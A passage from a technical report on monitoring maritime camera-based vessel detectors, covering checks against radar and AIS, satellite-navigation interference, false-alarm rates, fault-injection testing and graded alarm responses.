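AIS can also leave out a vessel or put it in the wrong place. *DAS-AIS Association Patterns for Vessel Monitoring on an Operational Subsea Fibre Link* (2026) compares AIS with vibrations picked up by a fibre-optic cable on the seabed. In one case the cable registered what could have been a passing vessel, but AIS did not show the vessel there at the critical time. In another, the cable registered a similar signal and there was no AIS data at all. The paper concludes that AIS records what vessels choose to report and is not a definitive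 reference.

Some AIS reports are deliberately false. *Data integrity vs. inference accuracy in large AIS datasets* (2025) points out that AIS cannot verify who sent a message or whether someone has altered it, so navigators need to compare messages with radar and with what they can see. Requiring radar to confirm each AIS vessel will exclude most invented ships.

Radar gives less protection against a false identity, which *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness on Inland Waterways* (2025) lists as another form of deception. Suppose a 20-metre boat 5 nautical miles away broadcasts the details of a 200-metre ship. Radar confirms that something is there, and the software calculates that it should be 34 pixels wide, but the boat covers only about 3. The software will then count a miss against the detector, even though the detector could not have been expected to see the boat. A typing error in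 the broadcast length would have the same effect.

### Satellite-navigation interference

Most of these errors affect one vessel at a time, but interference with satellite navigation can affect every ship in an area. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so receivers lose their position. Ships get their AIS positions from these receivers, so both jamming and spoofing can corrupt their AIS reports.

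Navigation interference was widespread in late 2026. On 12 November, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which issues security advice to merchant ships, reported that interference had increased in the Arabian Gulf and was continuing in the Strait of Hormuz (JMIC, 2026). Five days later, Harding (2026) reported in *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* that up to 1,000 ships a day were being targeted near the strait.

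Northern Europe had GPS interference too. *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* (Katola, 2026) maps areas of the Baltic where more than 10% of aircraft had trouble with GPS on 22 November. Aircraft can pick up signals from much farther away than ships can, so these reports don't show how many ships lost their positions.

The effect on the check is much like that of an error in the ship's own position. Strict matching limits leave the monitor with too few trials, while loose ones can cause false misses. Those misses will cluster because the same interference can last for hours and affect many vessels.

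Besides interference, crews' own choices may make AIS scarce in these waters. JMIC also reported that Iranian attacks and pressure over routes fell particularly on ships with AIS switched on, which gives crews a reason to switch it off. Each ship that does so leaves the monitor with one fewer eligible target.

### Radar clutter, hidden vessels and poor calibration

False radar echoes rarely match an AIS position, but a chance match becomes more likely when the matching limits are loose or AIS positions are unreliable. Liu and colleagues missed about a fifth of the true pairs between radar and AIS. A monitor that missed as many would have fewer vessels to count, so it would take longer to detect a failure, though the missed pairs would not directly cause false alarms.

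Hidden vessels are a more direct cause of false alarms. At Rees, a ship passing close to the camera could completely hide one on the far side. Suppose the software can't identify these cases, and 10% of the targets it counts as eligible are hidden. A detector that misses 10% of the visible vessels will then appear to miss 19% of the eligible targets. Under the earlier rule of six misses in 20 trials, the chance of a false alarm in each window rises from 1.1% to about 16%, which in steady traffic means about one false alarm an hour.

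Running the commissioning trial in the same port, rather than in open water, would avoid most of these alarms because the baseline would include the hidden vessels. This is another reason to measure the baseline separately for each kind of water.

Poor calibration can cause misses in any traffic. The Hamburg researchers tested their calibration on landmarks such as the corners of buildings. The predicted points were off by an average of 12 pixels with a full model of the camera's position and direction, and by about 60 with a simpler method that treats the scene as flat. The camera had also moved slightly from time to time, so they had to calibrate each view separately.

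Delays in the video have a similar effect. In the webcam study, network delays gave some images the wrong timestamp, and the software predicted positions well ahead of the actual vessels. The video stream also repeated some old images. On a ship, a repeated image could make the detector appear to miss vessels that had since moved, so the monitor should check that each frame is new before it counts a trial.

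### How many alarms are real

Even a monitor with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if real failures are rarer still. Suppose the detector fails in one hour out of every thousand, the monitor catches 90% of these failures, and each healthy hour has a 1% chance of a false alarm. In 100,000 hours of operation there would be:

- 100 hours with a failure, which produce 90 real alarms
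- 99,900 healthy hours, which produce 999 false alarms

share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 8%

About 11 out of 12 alarms would therefore be false. The 1% false-alarm chance is realistic for a well-designed monitor, since the CUSUM with a threshold of 7 gave one false alarm about every 80 hours in steady traffic. The failure rate is assumed, because nobody has published one for ships' camera detectors.

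| Assumptions | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As above | 8% |
| The monitor catches every failure | 9% |
| The false-alarm chance falls to 0.1% an hour | 47% |
| The detector fails in one hour per hundred | 48% |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of ten would let the crew trust an alarm much more, while catching the last 10% of failures would make little difference to that trust. Much of the reduction in false alarms could come from better matching and eligibility rules, without changing the camera detector.

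An alarm is useful even when only 8% of alarms are real, because it raises the chance that the detector has failed from 0.1% to 8%. That justifies a quick look at the lens and the video. An hour without an alarm lowers the chance from 0.1% to about 0.01%, provided that there were enough trials and the failure is of a kind the monitor can detect.

A second alarm in the next hour may add little evidence of a real failure, because many causes of false alarms last for hours. If the cause of a first false alarm has a 50% chance of causing another, the second alarm raises the probability of a real failure only from 8% to about 14%. If false alarms were independent, it would raise the probability to about 89%. The crew would learn more by checking for interference, hidden vessels and calibration errors than by waiting for the alarm to repeat.

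The crew also has to deal with alerts from the detector itself. In *Machine vision*, Warrelmann (2026), the chief executive of SEA.AI, acknowledges that false alarms and alert fatigue are legitimate concerns, particularly in busy waterways. A monitor also gets the most trials in these waterways, and hidden vessels and matching errors are most common there.

### Failures that affect only small objects

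The monitor may catch fewer than the assumed 90% of failures, because the targets eligible for the check are mostly larger vessels and some failures affect only the detection of kayaks, swimmers and floating debris.

Suppose a slightly blurred lens prevents the detector from finding anything narrower than 15 pixels. The detector still finds the 62-metre ferry at 2 nautical miles, where it is 26 pixels wide in the NavEYE image. A 4-metre kayak seen side-on at 500 metres is only about 13 pixels wide, so the detector will miss it until it comes within about 420 metres. If the eligible targets are all ships like that ferry, the disagreement rate will not change.

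Including a few small vessels in the count does little to reveal a fault that affects only them. Suppose they make up 5% of the trials, and a faulty software update raises their miss rate from 30% to 70% while the miss rate for large ships stays at 5%. The overall miss rate rises only from 6.25% to 8.25%, which means less than one extra miss in 40 trials on average.

Counting small vessels separately would reveal this fault, but slowly. At two trials a minute overall, there would be one small vessel every 10 minutes. A CUSUM designed for a rise from 30% to 70%, with a threshold of 7, would need about 21 of these trials, which would take three and a half hours. If the detector also marks buoys, charted buoys could provide more small targets, although a buoy doesn't look much like a swimmer.

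The count leaves out missed objects that radar and AIS don't pick up either. Orca AI reports that in the trial between Italy and Malta, its detector found several small craft with no meaningful radar signature. One was an unlit wooden boat that had drifted from its mooring at night, and the officer on watch first learned of it from the thermal camera. If the detector had missed that boat, a check against radar and AIS would almost certainly have recorded nothing. Close agreement with radar and AIS is therefore good evidence that the detector finds ships but weak evidence that it finds small objects.

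### When the camera and radar fail together

Heavy rain degrades several sensors at once, which can lead to a common-cause failure. The monitor can then miss a camera failure because vessels that disappear from radar are no longer counted when the camera is checked.

Suppose AIS correctly reports 20 ships that the camera could see in clear weather. Radar tracks all 20 and the detector finds 18, so the disagreement rate between radar and the detector is 10%. Heavy rain then starts, and radar tracks only the 10 closest and largest ships. The detector finds nine of these and none of the others. The disagreement rate is still 10%, but the detector now misses 11 of the 20 ships.

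The best sign that the reference has become unreliable here is the number of ships that appear on AIS alone, which has risen from zero to 10. These ships are poor evidence of a fault in the detector, but when many appear at once, the monitor should alert the crew that the reference is unreliable. A falling number of trials is a sign of the same problem, and neither sign depends on the camera.

### When AIS supplies the training labels

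A detector and AIS can also miss the same ships because of how engineers trained the detector. Labelling ships by hand is slow, so both Hamburg studies used AIS to help label images automatically. The 2025 study began with 4,176 images and kept the 3,753 in which the software found at least one match. Vessels without a match got no label, even when they were clearly visible.

In the checked sample, that would leave 147 of the 581 vessels unlabelled, 141 of them because they had no usable AIS data. If engineers trained a detector on such images without correcting the labels, the unlabelled boats would count as background, and the detector could learn to ignore the kinds of boat that seldom carry AIS. It might still find nearly every ship that does carry AIS, in which case a check against AIS would not reveal the problem.

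This risk has not been measured. The Hamburg researchers did not train the detectors in these studies on AIS-made labels, and their work gives no evidence that makers of commercial ship detectors do. A shipowner could ask the maker how it labelled its training images and whether people added the vessels without AIS. Radar has similar gaps, so labels made from radar could cause the same problem.

### False detections need a separate count

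A detector can also fail by marking waves, reflections or wakes as vessels. The disagreement rate counts only misses, so the monitor would indicate no fault even as the crew saw the screen fill with false vessels.

False detections can even lower the disagreement rate. Suppose a degraded detector misses 40% of eligible targets but produces so many false boxes that 30% of the missed targets have one inside their gate. The software counts those targets as hits, so the apparent miss rate falls to 28%.

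Comparing total numbers of vessels would be even worse, because duplicate and false detections can offset misses. On the second day at Rees, the software counted 68 vessels when 66 had passed, which the thesis describes as 102% efficiency. A manual check found that the detector had missed 18 vessels, so it must have found only 48 of the 66, and about 20 of its detections were duplicates or false. Many of the duplicates arose when one ship passed behind another and the software counted it again. The thesis concludes that a spell of heavy rain that day did not reduce the detector's accuracy, but its measure of accuracy could not have shown whether it did.

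The monitor should therefore also count how many detections per hour match neither radar nor AIS. It can't treat them all as false. In the Hamburg sample, nearly a quarter of the visible vessels had a camera detection but no usable AIS data, and on a ship such detections might include the kayaks that the crew most needs to know about. The normal rate will also depend on the place and season, and will be higher near a marina on a summer afternoon than offshore on a winter night.

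A sudden rise in camera-only detections is a reason to look at the images. If someone checks 50 of them and finds that 40 are waves, the detector is producing false detections, which the miss count doesn't include. If 45 are small boats, the detector is working well and the rise reflects an increase in small-boat traffic.

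## Testing the check before relying on it

Most of the false-alarm rates and delays given so far are calculated, and real traffic, spray and late data will sometimes break the assumptions behind them. To find out how much this matters before a detector fails at sea, engineers can add faults to recordings of voyages on which the detector worked properly and see whether the monitor raises an alarm.

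### Replaying voyages with added faults

The recording must include the camera images, not just the detector's bounding boxes, because a fault changes the image and the detector must then process the changed image. It also needs the radar tracks, AIS messages, the ship's heading, position and motion, and light and visibility readings, all with their original timestamps.

The monitor processes each recorded voyage at least twice. The first run uses the untouched recording, so any alarm is false. The second run adds a fault that begins at a known time. Both runs use the eligibility rules, gates, baseline and threshold that the monitor will use at sea. Traffic and weather are identical in both runs, so any difference in the results comes from the fault.

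| Added fault | How to add it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Covered lens | Draw a patch over the same part of every image | Alarm |
| Blur | Smooth the image, at several strengths | Alarm once the detector misses more vessels |
| Fog | Reduce contrast with distance and change the visibility readings to match | Report that there are no eligible targets |
| Low light from a wrong exposure | Darken the image and add noise, but leave the light readings alone | Alarm |
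| Shifted camera | Move the image 82 pixels sideways, like a 3° turn of the NavEYE camera | Report a constant offset, not misses |
| Delayed feed | Deliver each image 3 seconds late, stamped with its arrival time | Report a timing error |

To add fog, the tester blends each part of the image with the brightness of the fog:

foggy brightness = clear brightness × t + fog brightness × (1 − t)

Here t is the share of contrast left at that distance. If visibility is 2 nautical miles, a ship 1 nautical mile away keeps about 22% of its contrast. On a scale from 0 to 255, fog with a brightness of 200 would change that ship's dark hull from a brightness of 60 to about 169. Radar can provide the distance to each ship.

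The tester must also decide what the other instruments would have recorded. If fog is added to the images while the visibility meter still shows clear air, the test imitates a camera fault, and the monitor should raise an alarm. Simulated rain must remove some radar tracks as well as degrade the image. Otherwise the test leaves out the common-cause failure in which ships disappear from both sensors and the disagreement rate stays the same.

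*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) introduces a free toolkit that adds faults to recordings from road vehicles. It has 94 routines, including 41 for cameras and 26 for radar, with four levels of severity. It can apply a fault to a chosen run of frames and labels each one, so the tester knows when the fault began. The paper shows examples of the altered data but does not measure how well any monitor detects the faults. A ship would need its own versions of some routines, particularly those for radar.

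The tests should also combine faults, since faults occur together in a storm. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) tested three ship detectors on simulated overhead images. Small and moderate losses of image quality caused no sudden breakdown, but combined losses reduced accuracy more than the same losses did separately. A monitor that passes separate tests for blur and low light could still behave unexpectedly on a blurred image taken at dusk.

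Some faults can be detected without comparing the camera with radar. *SUNSET* (2026), a test bed for robots, includes a disconnected camera and crashed software among its 11 faults, and its monitor can detect both from how often messages arrive. A ship should have that simple check too, and the test should confirm that the disagreement rate doesn't count a dead feed as a series of missed vessels.

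### Scoring the results

Some of the faults added for the test may not make the detector fail. Slight blur, for example, may visibly degrade the image while the detector still finds every ship, in which case the monitor should not raise an alarm. Before the test, the engineers should define a failure, such as a doubling of the normal miss rate. They can then check the detector's output against hand-labelled vessels to see which faults caused a failure.

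The delay is the time from when the detector first meets that definition to when the alarm is raised. The detector usually meets it as soon as a sudden fault begins, but if salt builds up over several days, it may not meet it until much later. The test faults should start at random points in the voyage, because the CUSUM total may be anywhere between zero and its threshold when a real fault begins.

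A monitor's alarm delay means little without the number of failures it missed. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (2026), a study of monitors for covered cameras, includes a simple rule that raised its alarms only four frames after the fault began but caught just three of the faults.

False alarms need separate figures for each condition, because an average over a whole voyage could hide a high rate in one of them. In the same study, the monitor had a special rule for rapid changes in brightness, yet still raised false alarms in about 22% of those cases, compared with 77% without the rule. A ship's camera faces similar changes when the sun comes out from behind a cloud or the ship passes under a bridge.

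An invented test report might look like this:

| Condition | Healthy hours | False alarms | False alarms per 100 hours | Failures missed | Median delay when caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 200 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 of 30 | 12 minutes |
| Clear night | 60 | 1 | 1.7 | 6 of 30 | 16 minutes |
| Rain | 20 | 2 | 10 | 15 of 30 | 25 minutes |
| All | 280 | 4 | 1.4 | 22 of 90 | 15 minutes |

The last row suggests that the monitor catches three in four failures and raises a false alarm about every 70 hours, but in rain it catches only half the failures and raises a false alarm every 10 hours.

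The report should also count the detector's false detections, because Liu and colleagues note that fog, low light, rain and reflections can cause these as well as misses.

Simulated faults only approximate real ones, so a few physical tests are worthwhile. While the ship is alongside and an officer is keeping watch, the crew could tape over part of the lens window or turn the camera by 3°. If the monitor responds very differently to the physical fault than to the simulated one, the simulation needs correcting.

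### Keeping tuning and test voyages apart

Engineers use some recorded voyages to choose the gates, proven ranges, baseline and threshold. They will prefer settings that give few false alarms on those voyages, so results from the same voyages will make the check look better than it is.

Suppose five settings are equally good, each averaging one false alarm every 40 hours. On a 40-hour recording, each has a 37% chance of raising none. If the results were independent, there would be a 90% chance that at least one setting raised none. The engineers would probably choose that setting, but at sea it would raise as many false alarms as the others.

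The final test therefore needs voyages that were not used to make those choices. The engineers should assign whole voyages, not individual images, to either the tuning set or the test set. Two images taken a second apart show almost the same scene, so putting one in each set would test the monitor on nearly the same material used to tune it. If the ship will sail new routes, some test voyages should come from routes missing from the tuning set.

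*TRIM* follows this practice with driving scenes. It used 560 scenes to train its monitor, another 140 to choose settings and 150 for the final test, with no scene in more than one group. The paper scores the monitor by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen frame with a missed object above a randomly chosen frame without one. Guessing would score 50% and a perfect monitor 100%. The best version scored 73.6% on the 140 scenes and 70.4% on the test scenes. The paper attributes the drop to differences between the scenes, but choosing the settings on the 140 scenes may also have contributed.

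If the engineers change the threshold because of a bad test result, they need recordings from new voyages for the next test, since they have now used the old ones for tuning. A new version of the detector's network also requires another test, because it may change both the normal miss rate and the effect of each fault.

### How many quiet hours are enough

A monitor that raises no false alarms in a test may simply not have run for long enough. The rule of three gives the highest false-alarm rate that is still reasonably consistent with a test that had none:

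highest likely rate = 3 ÷ hours without a false alarm

The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no false alarms in T hours, which is e^(−rT) if false alarms occur independently at a steady rate r. This chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one false alarm.

The earlier calculation for the CUSUM gave one false alarm in 80 hours. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than this, the monitor needs to run for 3 × 80 = 240 hours without a false alarm. Yang and Wang ran a simulated vehicle 100 times without a false alarm, which by the same rule would give an upper limit of 3% of runs. Their figure of 3.6% matches a stricter calculation that allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.

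A few false alarms don't make a test useless, but the same claim then needs more hours:

| False alarms in the test | Hours needed to support one in 80 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 |
| 1 | 380 |
| 2 | 504 |
| 3 | 620 |

The engineers should fix the length of the test beforehand, since stopping as soon as the results look good would make the monitor seem better than it is. They should also expect a monitor to fail if it only just meets the claim. A monitor that averages one false alarm every 80 hours has only a 5% chance of getting through 240 hours without one, while a monitor that averages one every 800 hours has a 74% chance.

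These hours must contain vessels. At two trials a minute, 240 hours provide 28,800 trials. At four trials an hour, as on an ocean crossing, the same number would take 7,200 hours, or 300 days. The hours must also differ from one another, so replaying one 10-hour voyage 24 times doesn't count as 240 hours, and 240 quiet hours on clear days provide almost no evidence about rainy nights.

The rule also works for missed failures. If the monitor catches all 30 faults in a test, it could still miss up to about 10% of faults in general. But 30 copies of one fault on the same afternoon would be much weaker evidence than 30 faults spread over different voyages.

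### How much a covered camera matters

In a 2023 study from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), *Integrity Assessment of Maritime Object Detection Impacted by Partial Camera Obstruction*, Costa de Oliveira, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues ran such fault tests on a ship detector. They used images from a fixed harbour camera in Bremerhaven. They trained a standard detector, Faster R-CNN, to find seven classes of ship, then tested it on 200 images containing 672 ships.

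The researchers drew simulated obstructions over every ship in these images. The patches covered 20% to 90% of the box around the ship, started from different sides or the centre, and ranged from nearly black to bright grey. They tried 176 combinations. A detection counted as correct if its centre lay inside the ship's true box and it gave the right class.

Correct detections fell almost linearly as the patches grew. The average F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, dropped from about 0.9 with no obstruction to about 0.1 with the largest patches. The score for cargo ships, however, stayed near 0.5 when patches covered 40% to 90% of the ship, and the researchers could not explain why. False detections and wrong classes peaked when the patches covered 50% to 60% of the ship. Above that range, the detector often found nothing.

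The detector gave correct detections confidence scores close to 1 on clear images. When about 60% of the ship was covered, correct detections had scores similar to those of misclassified ships on clear images. A confidence threshold chosen for a clean lens could therefore reject correct detections when the lens is dirty.

These losses don't convert directly into a disagreement rate. The F1 score penalises labelling a tug as a tanker, but a monitor that only checks whether the camera found a vessel would count that as a hit. More importantly, the simulated patches followed the ships, while real dirt stays in one part of the image and affects only the ships behind it.

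If dirt completely blocks a tenth of the camera's view and ships are spread evenly across it, a detector that normally misses 10% of vessels will miss 19%. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 40% will probably not raise an alarm soon, because its total tends to rise only when the miss rate is above about 23%. The CUSUM designed for a rise to 20% would need about 190 trials to raise one, or just over an hour and a half in steady traffic.

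Keeping a separate CUSUM total for each tenth of the view would find this fault sooner. The total for the blocked part would reach the threshold after six misses, or about half an hour. Each total would receive only a tenth of the trials, so all ten together would raise about as many false alarms as one total for the whole view. Running the ten totals alongside the whole-view total would roughly double the false alarms but cover both a small patch of dirt and a fault that affects the entire image.

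### The dependability cage

The DLR researchers tested a detector, but a group at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany has tested a monitor that compares a road vehicle's camera with its lidar. The group calls the surrounding safety system a dependability cage.

Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, began with a one-eighth-scale model car. Their monitoring software calculates a safety zone around the car from data including its speed, steering angle and dimensions. It discards objects outside the zone, then compares the camera network's list of objects inside it with the lidar network's by type, distance, width and height. It reports an inconsistency if the lists differ by more than set limits or if an object appears in only one of them.

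The car stood still in all three tests. In the first, with a wooden dummy outside the zone, only the lidar network detected it, and the monitor correctly ignored the difference. In the second, the dummy was inside the zone. Again only the lidar network detected it, and the monitor reported an inconsistency. In the third, both networks detected a traffic light in the zone, and the monitor reported agreement.

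These tests show that the comparison works as designed, but three scenes are too few to estimate an error rate. The monitor treats two empty lists as agreement, so it would raise no alarm if both networks missed the dummy. Both lists took their distances from the same lidar data, so an error in that data could affect both.

By 2026 the group had moved to a full-size car. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which several networks vote on the objects in the safety zone, and the software leaves out any network that disagrees with the majority. A separate monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data and can switch the car to a simpler lidar method that doesn't use AI.

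The researchers tested parts of this design in a car park with a Volkswagen ID.3. They put a poster of a car on a box in the road. The camera network labelled it a truck, but the lidar network did not recognise a vehicle. When the poster entered the safety zone, the monitor reported the disagreement and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor could not use a majority vote to identify which was wrong.

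In the other test, a person lay in the road. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. The researchers retrained the network on the recording and repeated the scene. The network then recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Because the retraining and the second test used the same scene, the result doesn't show that the network would recognise someone lying in a different position or place.

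Aslam and colleagues describe the evaluation as qualitative. They did not measure false alarms, missed failures or delays, and they did not test the switch to the simpler lidar method. They plan to measure performance on public roads.

A ship could use a safety zone to decide which missed vessels need immediate attention. But the zone would be a poor basis for the disagreement rate, because a ship may have very few vessels close ahead. Counting trials over a wider area provides more evidence, before a dangerous encounter, of whether the detector is failing.

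### Sea trials at Plymouth

In *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025) of the University of Plymouth applied a related idea at sea, using camera, radar and AIS together. They wanted to protect a vessel's software from deliberately manipulated inputs. They collected data with the uncrewed vessel Bauza off Plymouth between 2022 and 2024.

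The system uses three neural networks, one each for the camera image, the radar display and the AIS display. Each network gives every contact a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then checks whether the other sensors support the contact, its position is plausible and its size matches. Each check raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. The system shows the operator the new score rather than removing doubtful contacts.

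The researchers demonstrated the system at sea and calculated its errors on recorded scenes. Each error is the difference between the confidence score and the right answer, which is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one.

| Test | Average error without the checks | Average error with the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Manipulated camera image | 0.50 | 0 |
| Manipulated radar and AIS displays | 0.69 | 0.54 |
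| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.71 | 0 |
| Three false contacts | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Five false contacts | 0.78 | 0.64 |

The checks helped in every test, but the paper's headline result, an error reduction of up to 100% for false contacts, applies only to one false contact at a time. With three, the error fell by 13%. Ordinary image compression did better than the checks against the manipulated displays, with an error of 0.33, but Walter and colleagues note that it can erase small, distant vessels.

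All the manipulated tests added false vessels, but a degraded camera detector usually misses real ones. Since a missed vessel has no camera contact, the system has no camera score to lower. It may instead lower its confidence in the radar and AIS contacts, because the camera no longer supports them. For example, if salt on the lens makes the camera detector miss a ferry, and a failed check subtracts 0.3, the ferry's radar score could drop from 0.7 to 0.4.

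The system also evaluates each contact separately and doesn't count disagreements over time. If the detector's miss rate slowly rose from 5% to 15%, the operator would see a few more doubtful contacts each day but no warning that the detector was getting worse. The researchers did not test gradual degradation, but their recordings and matching method could be a good starting point for such a test, since the data come from all three sensors on a real vessel.

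Walter and colleagues also report that the system effectively disregarded camera contacts that had no radar echo despite being large and close enough for radar to detect. This helps against false images but, like a majority vote, could reject a real wooden boat.

### Monitors that read the network's own signals

All these comparisons depend on another sensor. A monitor can instead examine the signals inside the detector's network, which are available even when the sea is empty. Two papers from 2026 do this, one to detect degraded images and the other to detect missed objects.

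In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) added a small branch to several existing detectors. They trained it to place images with the same kind of damage, such as blur or noise, close together, whatever the images showed. The monitor measures how far a new image lies from the average clean one. On everyday photographs with artificial damage, its best AUROC was 88.6% for the mildest damage and 97.1% for the most severe.

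Real weather was harder, with AUROCs of 68.9% for heavy snow, 77.4% for dense fog and 78.8% for heavy rain in one collection of road images. Adding artificial weather to the training raised these to 71.9%, 81.5% and 86.7%. This is another reason to include real bad weather in the test voyages, not just simulated fog.

Becker and colleagues acknowledge that a damaged image doesn't always cause a miss. A detector can also miss a vessel in a perfect image. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) therefore trained their monitor on images labelled by whether a detector had missed a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image if the two don't relate to each other as they do on safe images.

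The researchers used separate images to set the threshold so that the monitor would wrongly reject about 5% of safe images. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs the monitor accepted. With the same threshold, the monitor raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4% in images with rain, snow or fog. The paper's conclusion also gives about 85% for new kinds of image, but its results for six such kinds average 34.2% with the monitor and 29.1% without it.

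A false-alarm rate of 5% per image is also far too high for a ship to raise an alarm every time the monitor flags an image. At one image every 30 seconds, it would mean about six false alarms an hour. The monitor's results would need their own window or CUSUM. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, the lidar monitor in *TRIM* also flagged 76% of the frames without one.

Neither camera monitor was designed for ships, but the way each works suggests which faults it could catch:

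| Fault | Check against radar and AIS | Image-damage monitor | Missed-object monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred lens with ships in view | Yes, after enough misses | Probably, from a single image | Possibly |
| Blurred lens on an empty sea | No, because there are no trials | Probably | Uncertain |
| Sharp image, but the network misses ships | Yes | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Camera turned by a few degrees | Yes, as a constant offset | No | No |
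| Missed kayak that is not on radar or AIS | No | Only if the image is damaged | Possibly, after training on kayaks |

The three methods miss different failures, so combining them is useful. The image-damage monitor could warn of a dirty lens before the ship meets any traffic, while the check against radar and AIS could reveal a bad software update that leaves the image sharp. The missed-object monitor might help with small craft, but someone would first have to label many images in which the detector missed them.

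A second monitor can also make an alarm more convincing. In the earlier example, 90 of 1,089 alarms were real, or about 8%. Suppose an image-damage monitor also flags 80% of the real failures but only 5% of the false alarms. Both monitors would then flag 72 real failures and about 50 false alarms, so about 59% of the alarms they share would be real. The true figure could be lower because rain could trigger both monitors at once. The engineers should therefore test the combination on the reserved voyages too, rather than calculate its performance from each monitor's separate results.

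Requiring both monitors to agree before any alarm would be a mistake, because a faulty network would then raise no alarm when the image was clear. Letting either monitor raise an alarm catches more kinds of failure, but two monitors that each average one false alarm every 80 hours would together produce about one every 40 hours.

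## Choosing what an alarm should trigger

If real failures are rare, most alarms will be false, so the right response depends partly on what it costs when the detector turns out to be healthy. Washing the lens costs almost nothing, while stopping in a busy channel could cause a collision. A response is worthwhile if:

chance of a real failure × benefit if it is real > chance of a false alarm × cost if it is false

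In the earlier example, 8% of alarms were real. At that rate, an action is worth triggering only if its benefit in a real failure is at least 11.5 times the harm it does in a false alarm. A lens wash easily meets that threshold, but an emergency stop may not. If an image-damage monitor also detects a problem, the chance that the alarm is real rises to 59%, and the benefit needs to be only 0.7 times the harm.

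### Graded responses

The totals in this table refer to the CUSUM designed for a rise in misses from 10% to 40%.

| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the detector is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Any miss of an eligible target | Storage space |
| Wash the lens and run a self-test | A total of 4 | A few seconds without a clear view |
| Lower the camera's assumed detection probability | A total of 7, with the misses traced to the camera | False radar tracks last longer |
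| Alert the officer or remote operator | A total of 7 | A few minutes of attention |
| Slow down or widen passing distances | An alarm that continues after the wash and self-test, in waters where it matters | Lost time, and poorer steering at low speed |
| Hand over control | A continuing alarm on a ship whose automatic navigation relies on the camera | The operator's time, and the risk of a rushed handover |
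| Enter a fallback state | The ship cannot continue safely with the steps above | Possible danger to this ship and others |

A healthy detector's total reaches 4 about once in 480 trials, or every four hours in steady traffic. That is too often to call an officer but fine for an automatic lens wash. When the detector really degrades, the total reaches 4 in about 13 trials and 7 in about 23, so the wash comes roughly five minutes before the alert. If salt caused the misses, the crew may never need to act. The software should still log each wash, because a lens that needs washing more and more often may have another fault.

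For the self-test, the software runs the network on the stored commissioning images. Identical results don't cancel the alarm, because the test bypasses the lens and camera. The test should run on spare computing capacity so that the lookout doesn't pause.

The log should record the time, range, bearing, light, visibility and result of every trial, with images of the misses. At 200 bytes per trial and two trials a minute, a year of results takes up about 210 megabytes without the images. Engineers can use these records to improve the baseline and to look for changes too slow to notice in a single voyage.

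The separate alert for a missed vessel on a collision course bypasses these steps.

### Discounting the camera without losing small boats

Suppose a radar track has a 90% chance of being a real vessel, and the camera finds nothing there. If the software assumes that the camera detects 90% of such vessels, the chance that the track is real falls to 47%. If it assumes 60%, the figure for the degraded detector, the chance falls only to 78%. Lowering the assumed detection probability therefore stops a failing camera from erasing good radar tracks.

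The software can keep using the camera's detections after an alarm about missed vessels, because a detector that misses four vessels in ten may still be right nearly every time it marks one. Rejecting its detections would help only if the fault also produced many false ones, which the monitor counts separately. Raising the required confidence score is risky too, since a dirty lens can lower the scores of correct detections.

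The following invented example shows what is at stake. It assumes that the sensors miss objects independently.

| Object | Radar | AIS | Healthy camera | Degraded camera | Found by any sensor, healthy camera | Found by any sensor, degraded camera | Found by any sensor, no camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferry | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.75% |
| Yacht without AIS | 70% | 0% | 85% | 50% | 95.5% | 85% | 70% |
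| Kayak | 10% | 0% | 70% | 40% | 73% | 46% | 10% |

Switching off the camera barely changes the chance of finding the ferry, but it cuts the chance of finding the kayak from 46% to 10%. Nearly all of the check's evidence comes from vessels like the ferry, so the crew could easily underestimate the loss. The alert should therefore warn that the ship may not detect small craft, and the display should keep showing objects that only the camera reports.

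The lower probability is for the tracker only, and the monitor keeps its commissioning baseline.

### Matching speed to detection range

Slowing down gives the ship more time to react to objects it detects late. Suppose the ship would detect a kayak at 600 metres with a healthy camera, but only at 300 metres with a degraded one. At 12 knots, that cuts the time before the ship reaches the kayak from 97 seconds to 49. Slowing to 6 knots restores the original time and shortens the stopping distance.

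Widening passing distances helps only with vessels that the ship already tracks. It leaves more room for errors in their estimated positions, but the ship can't steer around a kayak that no sensor has detected.

*Real-Time Controlled Safety Metric for Use in Autonomous Systems of Safety Relevance* (Shyshova, Jiang and Söffker, University of Duisburg-Essen, 2025) simulates an inland cargo vessel that adjusts its speed to what its sensors can detect. The vessel is 110 metres long and 11.4 metres wide, is loaded to 80% of capacity, and has lidar, radar and a camera. It travels along one kilometre of canal in changing weather.

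For each type of weather, they found the greatest distance at which the combined sensors had a 90% probability of detecting an object. They then limited the vessel's speed so that it could stop within that distance.

| Weather | Range at 90% detection probability | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 452 m | 6.36 m/s (12.4 knots) |
| Rain | 270 m | 5.86 m/s (11.4 knots) |
| Fog | 221 m | 5.14 m/s (10.0 knots) |

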